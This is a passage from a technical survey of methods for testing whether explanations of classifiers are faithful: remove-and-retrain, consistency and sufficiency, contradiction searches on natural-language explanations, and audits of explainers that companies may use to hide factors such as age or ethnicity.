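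Another drawback of ROAR, besides the computing time, is that it tests a different classifier from the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier too. That inference seems hasty to me. Suppose a review classifier uses only star ratings. A faithful explanation would name the stars, but if we remove them and retrain, the new classifier can learn from the adjectives and do nearly as well. An explanation that named both stars and adjectives would do much better in the test, though it would be wrong about the original classifier.

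Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has a similar problem. They generated artificial examples, each a list x of 16 numbers, with a label that depends on whether a hidden quantity z is positive:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four of the 16 numbers contain z. All 16 contain a shared disturbance η, typically about ten times as large as the contribution from z, and each has a little noise ε of its own. The experimenters removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no z. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining is misleading because it makes a terrible ranking look good.

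But a linear model trained on all 16 numbers would normally use the other 12 to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. A sound engineer might do the same with a second microphone pointed at the traffic. Unplugging that microphone makes the recording worse, even though the microphone never picked up the speaker's voice. The first model's accuracy probably fell because the model was relying on those 12 numbers, while the retrained models could cancel the disturbance using the remaining four. ROAR correctly identified which numbers carry information about the label, but this is a fact about the data, and an explanation is supposed to describe the model.

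The ranking of methods may also depend on the shape of the heatmaps. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a classifier can often make up for one missing pixel but not for a missing patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a test of this. Two methods with smooth heatmaps had scored slightly better on ROAR than the paper's proposed method, but blurring the proposed method's heatmaps closed the gap, even though blurring adds no information about the classifier. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues' controls removed random pixels and detected edges, not solid patches, so a control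 that removed random patches of the same size would have been useful.

### Recalculating after each removal

Retraining makes the redundancy problem worse, because the new model can learn to use cues that the old one ignored. Hooker and colleagues hoped that such cases would show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last redundant feature was removed. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, changed the procedure instead. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model relies on "great", a faithful explanation would rank that word first. With "great" masked, a retrained model can still use "really liked" to classify the review as positive. The original ranking might put those words near the bottom, because the original model did not rely on them.

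In *Recursive ROAR*, the experimenters mask the top 10% of words, retrain the model, and then recompute the importance scores for the new model before masking more. A faithful method should now rank "liked" as important. On a set of long medical records with many redundancies, the gradient method beat random masking only under the recursive procedure. To compare methods, the experimenters divide the area between the random curve and the method's curve by the largest possible area, which occurs if performance drops immediately to its level with everything masked. A perfect ranking scores 100% and a random one 0%.

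None of the four attribution methods tested was best across all eight datasets and both types of model. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with one type of model and −13.9% with the other. An attribution method's good result on one model is therefore little reason to trust it on another.

Masking can also reveal the correct label. If a method identifies "bad" as a strong sign of a negative review, the experimenters mask "bad" in the negative reviews. The word then remains mainly in positive reviews, in phrases such as "not bad at all", and the retrained model can learn that "bad" means positive. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that this can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more. They also accept that their test, like ROAR, assesses a type of model, not the particular model someone is using.

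### Training a model to expect gaps

A third approach is to train the original model on texts with missing words, so that it doesn't need retraining later. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa, a language model already trained to fill in masked words. While training it to classify texts, they left half of the examples intact and masked a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. This didn't reduce its performance on intact texts in any of 16 datasets.

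They also showed why ordinary training is not enough. When every word of a text is masked, a sensible model should predict the most common label. Ordinarily trained models did worse than if they had always predicted that label, so the masks must have been misleading them. The new training removed this problem. As a further check, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on texts masked according to an explanation with its activity on randomly masked texts, looking for statistically unusual patterns. This test can detect unfamiliar inputs but, as they point out, can't prove that inputs are familiar.

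The researchers could then mask words in the order of importance given by each of nine attribution methods and measure the performance of the same model. On a sentiment task, masking in the order given by plain gradients reduced performance by an average of 12.2 points more than random masking did. The figure was 51.6 points for leave-one-out, which masks each word by itself and records the change. Much of this lead came from using the direction of each word's effect, since masking only the words that support the right label can push the model towards the wrong one. When leave-one-out ignored direction, its figure was 16.6 points.

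The best method on this task, at 56.4 points, searched for the order of masking that does the most damage. Its result is useful for showing how high the score can go, but it isn't independent evidence of faithfulness, because the search used that same score to choose the explanation. The approach also requires people to train the model in this way and then use the trained version. For a chatbot that they can't retrain, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest mentioning redaction in the prompt, as in the film-review check described earlier.

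### Checking the tests against a known answer

All these procedures assume that the more damage removing a feature does, the more important that feature was to the model. A tester can check this directly by using a model whose reasons are already known. Madsen, Meade and colleagues describe two attempts to create such cases. Arras and colleagues invented an artificial task in which the correct explanation is known in advance. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial cues in real texts and checked whether attribution methods found them. Both were designed to grade explanations, but they could also be used to test a removal score, by checking whether it ranks an explanation that names the planted cue above one that doesn't.

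The result would still be hard to carry over to ordinary texts, where a model may behave quite differently than it does when an obvious cue is present. Zaman and Srivastava apply this idea to tests of language models' explanations, using altered models that reach the same answer for different reasons. The low scores they found are a reason to check removal tests in the same way before relying on them to rank explanations.

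## The same explanation should go with the same decision

Removal tests evaluate an explanation by damaging the input it describes, but explanations can also be tested by comparing many intact inputs. If a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should give that label to other photographs with the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues use this idea to define faithfulness as the "internal coherence" of an explanation system, meaning the classifier and the explainer together. They divide it into two measures.

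### Consistency and sufficiency

Let f(x) be the classifier's decision on an input x, and e(x) the explainer's explanation of that decision. *Same-explanation consistency* at x is the probability that an input with the same explanation also gets the same decision:

consistency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x))

*Sufficiency* takes in every input to which the explanation applies, even if the explainer gave that input a different explanation:

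sufficiency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′)

In both formulas, x′ is a random draw from the inputs the system receives in practice. Averaging over all x gives a score for the whole system.

Suppose that six photographs contain a zebra. The explainer gives "contains a zebra" as the explanation for four of them, of which the classifier labelled three savannah and one zoo. It explains the fifth, labelled savannah, by a baobab tree, and the sixth, labelled zoo, by a fence. For each savannah photograph explained by the zebra, consistency is 3/4, because three of the four photographs with that explanation are labelled savannah. Sufficiency is 4/6, because four of the six photographs that contain a zebra are labelled savannah.

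Sufficiency can also be higher than consistency. Sufficiency would have been 5/6 if the classifier had labelled both of the other photographs savannah. But perfect sufficiency guarantees perfect consistency, because an explanation applies to every input that receives it.

### Recovering the decision from the explanation

Consistency also measures how well someone could guess the decision from the explanation alone. Suppose a person hears only "contains a zebra" and guesses each label as often as it goes with that explanation, so she says savannah three times in four and zoo one time in four. She will be right 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 62.5% of the time. This is also the average consistency of the four photographs (three at 3/4 and one at 1/4), and Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the two figures are always equal. She would be right 75% of the time if she always guessed savannah, but they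 prove that guessing in proportion never makes more than twice as many errors as the best strategy.

An explanation can reveal the decision without giving any reason for it. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) describe an explainer that highlights a comma in every positive review and a full stop in every negative one, similar to the punctuation highlighter that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. It is perfectly consistent, although punctuation has nothing to do with the classifier's decisions. Measuring sufficiency reveals this if every review contains both marks, because "contains a comma" then applies to the negative reviews too.

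Even a good explainer can score low on sufficiency, because one input can contain another that has a different label. For example, the review "great" is positive, but "not great" is negative. No selection of words from the first review, even the whole review, can therefore guarantee a positive label. Weinbauer and colleagues found such pairs in nine of ten collections of texts, molecules and proteins. In a collection of film reviews that includes short phrases, 21% of the items had this problem. They used the correct labels, so these limits apply to any classifier that gets the labels right.

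### How explanation methods score

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests, and the results serve as the explanation. This explanation applies to exactly the inputs that receive it, so consistency and sufficiency are equal. If the tree is the classifier, both are perfect. If the tree only imitates a more complicated classifier, both measure how often that classifier makes the same decision for inputs with the same test results.

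A method called Anchors explains a decision with a rule that is meant to be enough to settle it. Dasgupta and colleagues applied it to the census record of a 38-year-old farm worker, whom a classifier had predicted to earn no more than $50,000. At a low precision setting, the rule applied to 7,438 records, 95% of which had the same prediction. At a high setting, a longer rule applied to 1,690 records, 98% of which had the same prediction. The exceptions lowered sufficiency but not consistency, which was 100% for both rules because Anchors had explained all the exceptions with other rules.

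LIME fails the consistency test on a classifier that Dasgupta and colleagues use as an example. The classifier gives one label when two numbers have the same sign and another when their signs differ, so (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different labels. LIME gives the same explanation for both, that the second number supported the label with a weight of 0.44 and the first didn't matter. This is a fair account of the classifier's behaviour near each point, where changing the sign of the second number would change the label. The explanation only leaves out which label the second number supported, so the failed test doesn't show that LIME described the classifier wrongly.

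Gradients, which give the slope of the classifier's score, have a similar problem. If the score is 2x − 1, the slope is 2 everywhere, so positive and negative decisions get the same explanation. Including the constant, −1, in the explanation would fix this.

SHAP, a method based on a rule from game theory for sharing out gains, is perfectly consistent. It divides f(x) − φ₀ among the features, where f(x) is the classifier's numerical score and φ₀ is the same for every input. Adding the parts to φ₀ recovers the score, and with it the decision. But people use SHAP to learn which words mattered, and its consistency tells us very little about whether it divides the credit correctly. Suppose φ₀ is 0.5 and a review scores 0.9, so that SHAP has 0.4 to divide among the words. An explainer that always gave the whole amount to a randomly chosen word would also be perfectly consistent.

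### Explanations that never repeat

To estimate consistency, a tester groups inputs by explanation and compares the model's decision on each input with its decisions on the rest of the group. An input with a unique explanation has no others to compare it with, and the estimator that Dasgupta and colleagues propose counts it as zero.

They also prove that no estimator can solve this problem in general. In one example, there are infinitely many inputs, half with each of two labels. One explainer gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency is trivially perfect. Another pairs each input with one that has the opposite label and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite sample almost certainly contains no complete pair, so the tester can't tell the two explainers apart.

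Dasgupta and colleagues tried the estimator on film reviews, using a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. They compared four ways of highlighting words, over five samples of 1,000 reviews:

| Highlighted | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| The words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
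| All the words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The true scores for highlighting everything are 1, but the estimates are zero because no two reviews were the same. Unique explanations lower the other estimates too. With two labels, even an explanation unrelated to the decision should have a consistency of at least 0.5, yet using the first word as the explanation scored 0.37. The differences between the rows therefore reflect how often the explanations repeat as well as how faithful they are.

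The more distinct explanations there are, the more data the tester needs. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this with decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true score was always 1. Very few records were enough for a tree with 64 possible explanations, but a tree with 2,048 needed 4,300 records before the estimate reached 0.9. Auditors face a related difficulty when each explanation is meant to hold only in a small region around one input.

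SHAP's explanations are lists of long decimals, which rarely repeat. On six datasets its estimated consistency was between 0.00 and 0.03, although its true consistency is perfect. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest treating similar explanations as the same, for example by rounding. On census data, rounding to two decimal places raised SHAP's score to 0.11, and rounding to one raised it to 0.95. Keeping only the order of the features gave 0.15. The score therefore depends heavily on how the tester decides which explanations count as the same.

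Rounding can also make the test too easy. When Dasgupta and colleagues rounded LIME's output to one decimal place on a bank's marketing data, almost no explanation was unique and consistency was 0.87. But if a classifier gives 93% of customers the same answer, randomly assigned explanations will get the same score (0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87). A consistency score needs to be compared with this kind of baseline.

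Consistency scores also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census records into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent of four methods in one group (0.93) and SHAP was in the other (0.89). They give the example of an animal classifier whose explanations ignore marsupials, which might be acceptable in North America but not in Australia.

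### Searching for contradictions

Explanations written in sentences rarely repeat word for word, and it is often unclear which other inputs they apply to. Before today's chat models, researchers trained smaller models to give an answer with a short written explanation, and they needed other ways to test those explanations.

Much of this work uses a collection called e-SNLI. Each item consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, tested a model that wrote its explanation first. A separate network then chose the label from the explanation alone. The same explanation would therefore always go with the same label,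 and the system would have perfect same-explanation consistency. They searched instead for explanations that contradict each other:

1. They trained a second model to work backwards from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis.
2. For each explanation from the original model, they generated statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by changing the sentence pattern. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously", for instance, becomes "Eat implies sleep".
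3. They gave each of these statements to the backwards model, which produced a hypothesis that might lead the original model to say it.
4. They gave the original model the old premise with the new hypothesis, and counted a success if its explanation exactly matched one of the contradictory statements.

One premise was "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair." Given the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." Given "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

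The search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test items. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of the pairs by hand, and 82 involved a realistic hypothesis. They therefore estimated that about 443 pairs were genuine, a success rate of 4.51%. They also read the explanations for the first 50 test items and for samples about women and snowboarding, and found no contradictions. Someone who read only a few dozen of the model's explanations could easily have concluded that it never contradicted itself.

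The 4.51% measures how well the search worked, not how often the model contradicts itself in normal use. Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, repeated the search on a newer model. It took ten days and succeeded on 2.19% of items. On the same model, their own version, which also replaced words with their opposites and nouns with unrelated nouns, took 40 minutes and succeeded on 12.88% of items.

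Jang and colleagues also found that better-sounding explanations are not always more consistent. On a set of common-sense questions, human judges preferred one model's explanations to another's (0.55 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the search found contradictions for 0.95% of the preferred model's items and 0.42% of the other's. Adding relevant background facts to the input reduced contradictions in every model they tried.

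Two contradictory explanations can't both be true, but the contradiction doesn't show which is false. In the snowboarding case, common sense shows which is false, but not whether either is *unfaithful*. For that, we would need to know what led the model to its answers. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers one question about a picture "because there is a dog in the image" and another "because there is no dog in the image". It may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in the model's perception. Treating a contradiction as evidence of unfaithfulness assumes that the model represents the facts the same way both times.

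### Whether answers and explanations break down together

A model that produces an answer and an explanation together might learn the two tasks separately. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) looked for signs of this in T5, a Google language model that they had trained to do both. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If some level of noise made the answers much worse but left the explanations good, or the reverse, the two could not be closely connected.

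On common-sense questions, the model's answers and explanations both held up to a noise variance of 15 and had both broken down by 20. When asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, the model answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation at every level tested up to 15. At 20, it repeated parts of the question and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger". The results on e-SNLI were similar.

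Wiegreffe and colleagues also adapted the remove-and-retrain procedure. When they masked the words that mattered most to the answer and retrained the model, its explanations were worse than after random masking. Masking the words that mattered most to the explanation likewise made its answers worse.

They describe both properties as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The noise test seems easy to pass. A model that made up an explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer would still lose both the answer and the explanation once it could no longer read the question. Masking has a similar weakness, since words such as "hamburger" and "friends" would matter to any relevant explanation, faithful or not.

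### Testing the reasons themselves

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) proposed two tests that depend on the content of an explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) later compared these tests with others on one set of models.

The *insertion test* adds one or a few words that change the model's answer, then checks whether the new explanation mentions any of them. In one example about a man in a black suit, the model answered "neutral" for the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" and "contradiction" for "A tall person in a blue suit". Its explanation for the second answer, "A man is not a tall person", does not mention "blue".

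The *reconstruction test* turns an explanation into a new input and checks whether the model gives the same answer. For one item, the model answered neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The new premise was "People are talking" and the new hypothesis was "They are having a chat". The model should have answered neutral again, according to its own explanation, but it answered entailment.

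Atanasova and colleagues ran the tests on four versions of T5, which differed in whether one model or two produced the answer and explanation, and in whether the explainer was told the answer. Besides e-SNLI, they used CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, and ComVE, in which the model picks the more nonsensical of two sentences. The table gives the range of failure rates across the four versions.

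| Task | Insertion test, all items | Insertion test, items whose answer changed | Reconstruction test, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 31–37% | 49–58% | 8–10% |
| CoS-E | 49–59% | 82–88% | not run |
| ComVE | 43–52% | 74–84% | 23–40% |

No version was consistently more faithful than the others. The insertion figures are high partly because the test makes many attempts. For each item, Atanasova and colleagues tried up to 16 random insertions and up to 16 chosen by a model trained to change the answer, and the item failed if even one insertion changed the answer and went unmentioned in the explanation. They warn against reading the result as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. A short explanation may also give one real reason and omit another, or the inserted word may have changed the answer by shifting the model's attention to a different part of the sentence.

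Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could also pass the insertion test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. They add that the test checks only whether the answer changes, so it counts an insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% but not one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

Their alternative inserts words at random and measures how far each insertion shifts the model's probabilities:

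shift = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over the possible answers y

P and Q are the probabilities before and after the insertion. The score is the correlation between the size of the shift from P to Q and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Explanations can no longer score well by repeating the whole input, because they would mention unimportant words as often as important ones.

The change affects which explanations look more faithful. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B, which answered first and then explained its answer. It failed the original insertion test in 24% of cases on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and 29% on e-SNLI, so its ECQA explanations looked slightly more faithful. But the correlation was only 0.08 on ECQA, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations often repeated large parts of the question, so they mentioned the important words along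 with many unimportant ones.

The reconstruction test is harder to cheat by copying, but it assumes that an explanation contains everything the model needs to reach the same answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues had already found that explanations written by people often leave some of this out. They trained one model to answer common-sense questions from only the explanation and the answer choices, and gave a second model the question as well. On the harder version of CoS-E, the first was right 69% of the time and the second 81%. On e-SNLI the gap was only one percentage point, perhaps because its annotators were told to write explanations that make sense by themselves.

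Missing context can't explain every failure, however. One ComVE item paired "Giraffes have long necks" with "Monkeys have long necks". The model correctly chose the second sentence as nonsensical, explaining that "Monkeys have short necks." Atanasova and colleagues then replaced the giraffe sentence with this explanation. This time the model chose its own earlier explanation as the nonsensical sentence, explaining that "Monkeys have long necks."

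## Checking an explainer that may be lying

A bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour is unlikely to admit it, because such discrimination is illegal. He will give a reason they might accept, such as their white shoes. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares him to a company that explains its software's decisions but has something to hide. The explanation methods in the last two sections could be wrong, but nobody built them to deceive.

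When a company keeps its classifier on its own server, customers can send in their details and get back a decision with an explanation, but they can't inspect the program. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" button works this way, and Le Merrer and Trédan cite research by Andreou and colleagues that found its explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading. A company might hide a factor because the law forbids using it, to protect a trade secret, or to stop customers from gaming the system.

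### What a customer can check

The man at the door can check that the reason is true of him, since he can see his shoes, and that it fits the decision, since he was not let in. Le Merrer and Trédan also require an explanation to hold as a general rule, so "refused because of white shoes" means that the bouncer refuses everyone in white shoes. If he does, skin colour made no difference in this case, because he would have refused anyone else in those shoes.

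The conditional doesn't imply their further claim, that the man can use the explanation to get in next time by changing what he did wrong. The bouncer might refuse everyone in white shoes and also everyone in a hat, so a man who came back in black shoes and a hat would still be refused.

A single explanation is never enough to show that the bouncer is lying, because some acceptable rule always fits one decision. But someone who watches the queue and sees another person in white shoes get in will know that the bouncer's rule against white shoes is false.

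### Incoherent pairs

Le Merrer and Trédan also define a test that works whatever reasons the bouncer gives. They divide the facts about a person into factors the company admits to using and those it hides. An *incoherent pair* is two inputs that have the same value for every admitted factor but get different decisions.

Let a stand for all the admitted factors of an input, h for its hidden factors, and f for the classifier. The inputs (a, h) and (a, h′) are an incoherent pair if

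f(a, h) ≠ f(a, h′)

Such a pair exists exactly when the hidden factors affect at least one decision. If there is a pair, its members differ only in their hidden factors, so changing those factors changes the decision. If there is no pair, let h₀ be any fixed value for the hidden factors. Then f(a, h) = f(a, h₀) for every a and h, since otherwise (a, h) and (a, h₀) would be a pair. A rule that uses only a and always fills in h₀ therefore reproduces every decision, which means the hidden factors affect none of them.

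The proof assumes that a and h together cover everything that affects the decision, and that the same input always gets the same decision. A bouncer who ignores skin colour but gets stricter as the club fills up might admit one man and refuse another just like him an hour later.

If the assumptions hold and both explanations in an incoherent pair mention only admitted factors, the pair refutes both explanations. The two people share all the admitted factors, so each explanation applies to both people and is false of one. Le Merrer and Trédan call such a pair a powerful proof that the company is covering something up, but a company whose software had come to depend on age without anyone noticing would produce the same pairs. Showing that anyone lied therefore takes other evidence.

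The absence of incoherent pairs doesn't show that the explanations are true, either. Suppose the bouncer openly judges people on their clothes, but blames a man's shoes when he really objected to the hat. His explanation is false, but there is no incoherent pair because he isn't hiding a factor. A company could also admit to using postcodes, and use them to infer people's ethnicity. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), the journal version of the paper, mentions this problem but sets it aside.

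A pair can be incoherent even if the bouncer gives each person a different reason, whereas a failure of same-explanation consistency requires two inputs with the same explanation.

### The German Credit experiment

A tester who tried every possible input would find any incoherent pair, but realistic classifiers have far too many inputs for that. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how long a random search would take. They used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each a good or bad credit risk. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict the labels and treated four features as the ones a bank would want to hide.

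For each network, they set aside 50 customers and gave each one the hidden features of each of the other 49, for a total of 2,450 tests. A test exposed an incoherent pair if the network changed its answer. This happened in 4.25% of tests on average when they swapped all four hidden features, and in 0.27% to 2.27% when they swapped one.

Le Merrer and Trédan report that a tester would need 160 to 2,555 pairs to be 99% confident of not missing a hidden influence. These figures look too high. If each test has a probability p of exposing a pair, n tests all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 1% when

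n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

| Hidden features swapped | Tests that exposed a pair | Pairs needed, as published | Pairs needed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 245 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,703 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 106 |

The published numbers match the formula's results for 99.9% confidence, except that the figures for employment and age seem to be reversed. Swapping employment exposed more pairs than swapping age, so it should need fewer tests.

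Even the published numbers of tests may be too low for a tester who faces one unknown network. The 4.25% is an average, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points, and Le Merrer's *bouncer problem*, the page for the experiment's code, shows an example run with only 2.6%. Suppose half of all networks expose a pair in 1.12% of tests and the other half in 7.38%, which gives the same average and spread. The tester would then have found no pair in about 15% of networks after 106 tests, and in about 8% after 160.

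Le Merrer and Trédan also tried giving one hidden feature a random value, such as an age from 18 to 100, instead of another customer's value. This exposed a pair in 8.09% of tests, more than five times the average for the four single-feature swaps (1.45%). This may be partly because two customers often have the same value for a feature, so swapping it changes nothing. But random values produce odd profiles, so a company might notice that someone is testing it.

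Pairs are easier to find when a hidden factor matters more. Le Merrer and Trédan relate this to *disparate impact*, the success rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of the favoured group. Under a rule of thumb from a US government agency, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Call the ratio α, and let P be the favoured group's success rate. If everyone who succeeds as a member of the disadvantaged group would also succeed as a member of the favoured one, the share of incoherent pairs is

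P(1 − α)

With a success rate of 50% and a ratio of 0.8, one pair in ten is incoherent, and 44 tests are enough for 99% confidence. Incoherent pairs can exist even when the ratio is 1. For example, a bank that preferred older applicants for mortgages and younger ones for car loans might approve both age groups equally often overall.

A regulator could easily run a few hundred tests, but a company may limit the number of queries a customer can send or block accounts that send too many. Customers could pool their results, but they would have to share details such as their savings. Le Merrer and Trédan also acknowledge in the journal version that a cleverer search method might find pairs efficiently.

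### Explanations that cover a small region

Searching for incoherent pairs doesn't use the content of the explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who compares explanations with decisions. It treats an explanation of the decision on x as a region R around x and a simple rule g that imitates the classifier f inside R. With Anchors, R is a set of ranges, such as ages 30 to 40 with under two years in the job, and g gives the same answer throughout. With gradients, R is a small ball around x, and g is linear, so it compares a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off. SHAP doesn't fit this description, because it isn't clear what region its explanations cover.

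The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of cases in its region that the rule gets wrong:

local loss = P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R)

The auditor chooses a threshold γ and estimates how many explanations have a local loss of at least γ. An average loss would be less informative, because a few terrible explanations could produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

*Locality* is the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region covers. An explanation that covers only the input x has a local loss of zero but is useless, because it only repeats the decision for x. If the region covers every input, the rule has to reproduce all of the classifier's decisions.

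The auditor in this framework receives a random sample of cases she didn't choose, such as last year's job applicants, with a decision and an explanation for each. If an explanation covers 1% of applicants, it will apply to about ten people in a sample of 1,000, and she can check whether their decisions match it. If it covers one applicant in a million, the sample will almost certainly contain nobody else to compare, so she couldn't tell if the company had made the explanation up.

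Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a cleverer analysis can't avoid this problem. Let λ be the locality, ε₁ the relative error that the auditor accepts in the threshold γ, ε₂ the error she accepts in her final estimate, and ε the larger of the two. For any method she uses, there is some classifier and some explainer for which she gets the wrong result at least a third of the time if her sample is no larger than

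c / (ε λ^(1 − c′ε))

where c and c′ are constants. When ε is small, this grows almost as fast as 1/λ. They also describe a method that is accurate with high probability, given a sample of roughly

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

ignoring logarithmic factors. It splits the sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations given for the other. The number of cases therefore has to grow roughly as 1/λ, and a sample that grows at this rate is also enough.

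### Locality on three spheres

An example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg shows how small λ can become. The data are split equally among three spheres, one inside another. The classifier labels points on the middle sphere "no" and points on the other two "yes". An explanation of a decision on the outer sphere consists of a ball and a linear rule, which divides the ball with a flat cut. The spheres curve too much inside a large ball for a flat cut to separate them. A flat cut may work in a small ball, but then the ball contains very little data.

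They prove that in d dimensions, such an explanation either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data. That limit is a third of the data in two dimensions, a ninth in three, and 3⁻¹⁹, or about one case in 1.16 billion, in 20. An auditor would then expect to go through about a billion cases to find even one other case in the region of a particular explanation, so she needs data on that order of magnitude, ignoring constant factors.

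The constants make a large difference here. An auditor who combines evidence from many explanations doesn't have to find a second case for each of them. In a sample of 34,000 there are more than a billion ways to match an explanation with another case, so about one match should turn up even at a locality of 3⁻¹⁹. The proof of the lower bound deals with this by constructing classifiers for which a few cases in the same region give no information, so that the auditor has to wait for a larger group. In the detailed version of the proof, the auditor is sure to have trouble only up to this number of cases:

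1/(2592 λ^(1 − 8ε))

With ε at 0.01, the formula gives about 84,000 cases in 20 dimensions but about 50 trillion in 40. These figures are only a rough guide, because the proof concerns explanations of the Anchors type, not linear ones.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect image explanations to have extremely small regions, since a map of the important pixels in one photograph is unlikely to work as a rule for others. Explanations for tables with few columns are easier to check. Each of the Anchors rules for the farm worker's census record, described in the last section, applied to more than a thousand records, so an auditor could check it with a modest sample.

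They conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations, and that a third party needs more access to the model. That seems too strong for tables like the census records. For small regions, the conclusion follows if users can only collect decisions as they come, but a group that can submit its own inputs has other options.

### Choosing the test inputs

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who chooses her inputs. She wants to know whether changing a particular feature alone can ever change the decision, which is the same as asking whether an incoherent pair exists when that feature is the only hidden factor.

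For a linear classifier, a truthful counterfactual explanation answers this in a single query. The explanation has to be the closest input that gets the other decision. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Suppose that a bank approves a loan if

3 × income + 4 × savings + 0 × age − 10 > 0

with each feature on a suitable scale. For an applicant with zero income and zero savings, the closest approved applicant has an income just over 1.2, savings just over 1.6 and the same age. Because the age is the same, the auditor knows that its weight is zero. If age had any weight, the closest counterfactual would have changed it.

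Other explanations help less. In the worst case, Anchors are no better than no explanations, though with typical Anchors the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries on one census dataset. For decision trees, which explain a decision by the path of tests that led to it, the number of queries can grow with the size of the tree. In practice, Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 54 queries for a credit tree with 1,030 nodes, compared with 905 for random testing.

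The single query works only if the explanation is honest. A bank that did use age could return a counterfactual with the same age and slightly larger changes to income and savings. The new applicant would get the loan, so the explanation would pass a check like the one on the résumé. But the bank would be lying when it claimed that no closer counterfactual exists. Yadav and colleagues suggest looking for one by sampling inputs nearer to the original, but they warn that verifying closeness can be computationally hard for some types of classifier. They add that the auditor can't detect the deception at all if every decision and explanation the company provides comes from one other model.

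An auditor who trusts the decisions but not the explanations can still catch the bank lying if the classifier is linear. The decision changes from no to yes between the original applicant and the counterfactual. She tests the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on, halving the gap each time. After 20 tests she has a refused applicant and an approved one who are almost identical. If she makes the refused applicant older, and then younger, one of the two changes should get the loan approved, unless age has almost no weight.

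The method works because hidden factors are most likely to change decisions that are already close. A bouncer who discriminates by skin colour will probably still turn away a white man in swimming trunks, so an organisation trying to catch him would do better to send two men of different skin colours who only just meet the dress code.

Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, automated the search for individual discrimination in classifiers of any kind. Their program uses LIME to estimate which conditions led to a decision, then reverses one of them to reach a part of the classifier it hasn't tried. When it finds a person for whom the decision depends on a protected attribute such as gender, it looks for similar people by changing details that probably matter little. They report that it produced 3.72 times more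 successful tests than an earlier program that picked values at random.

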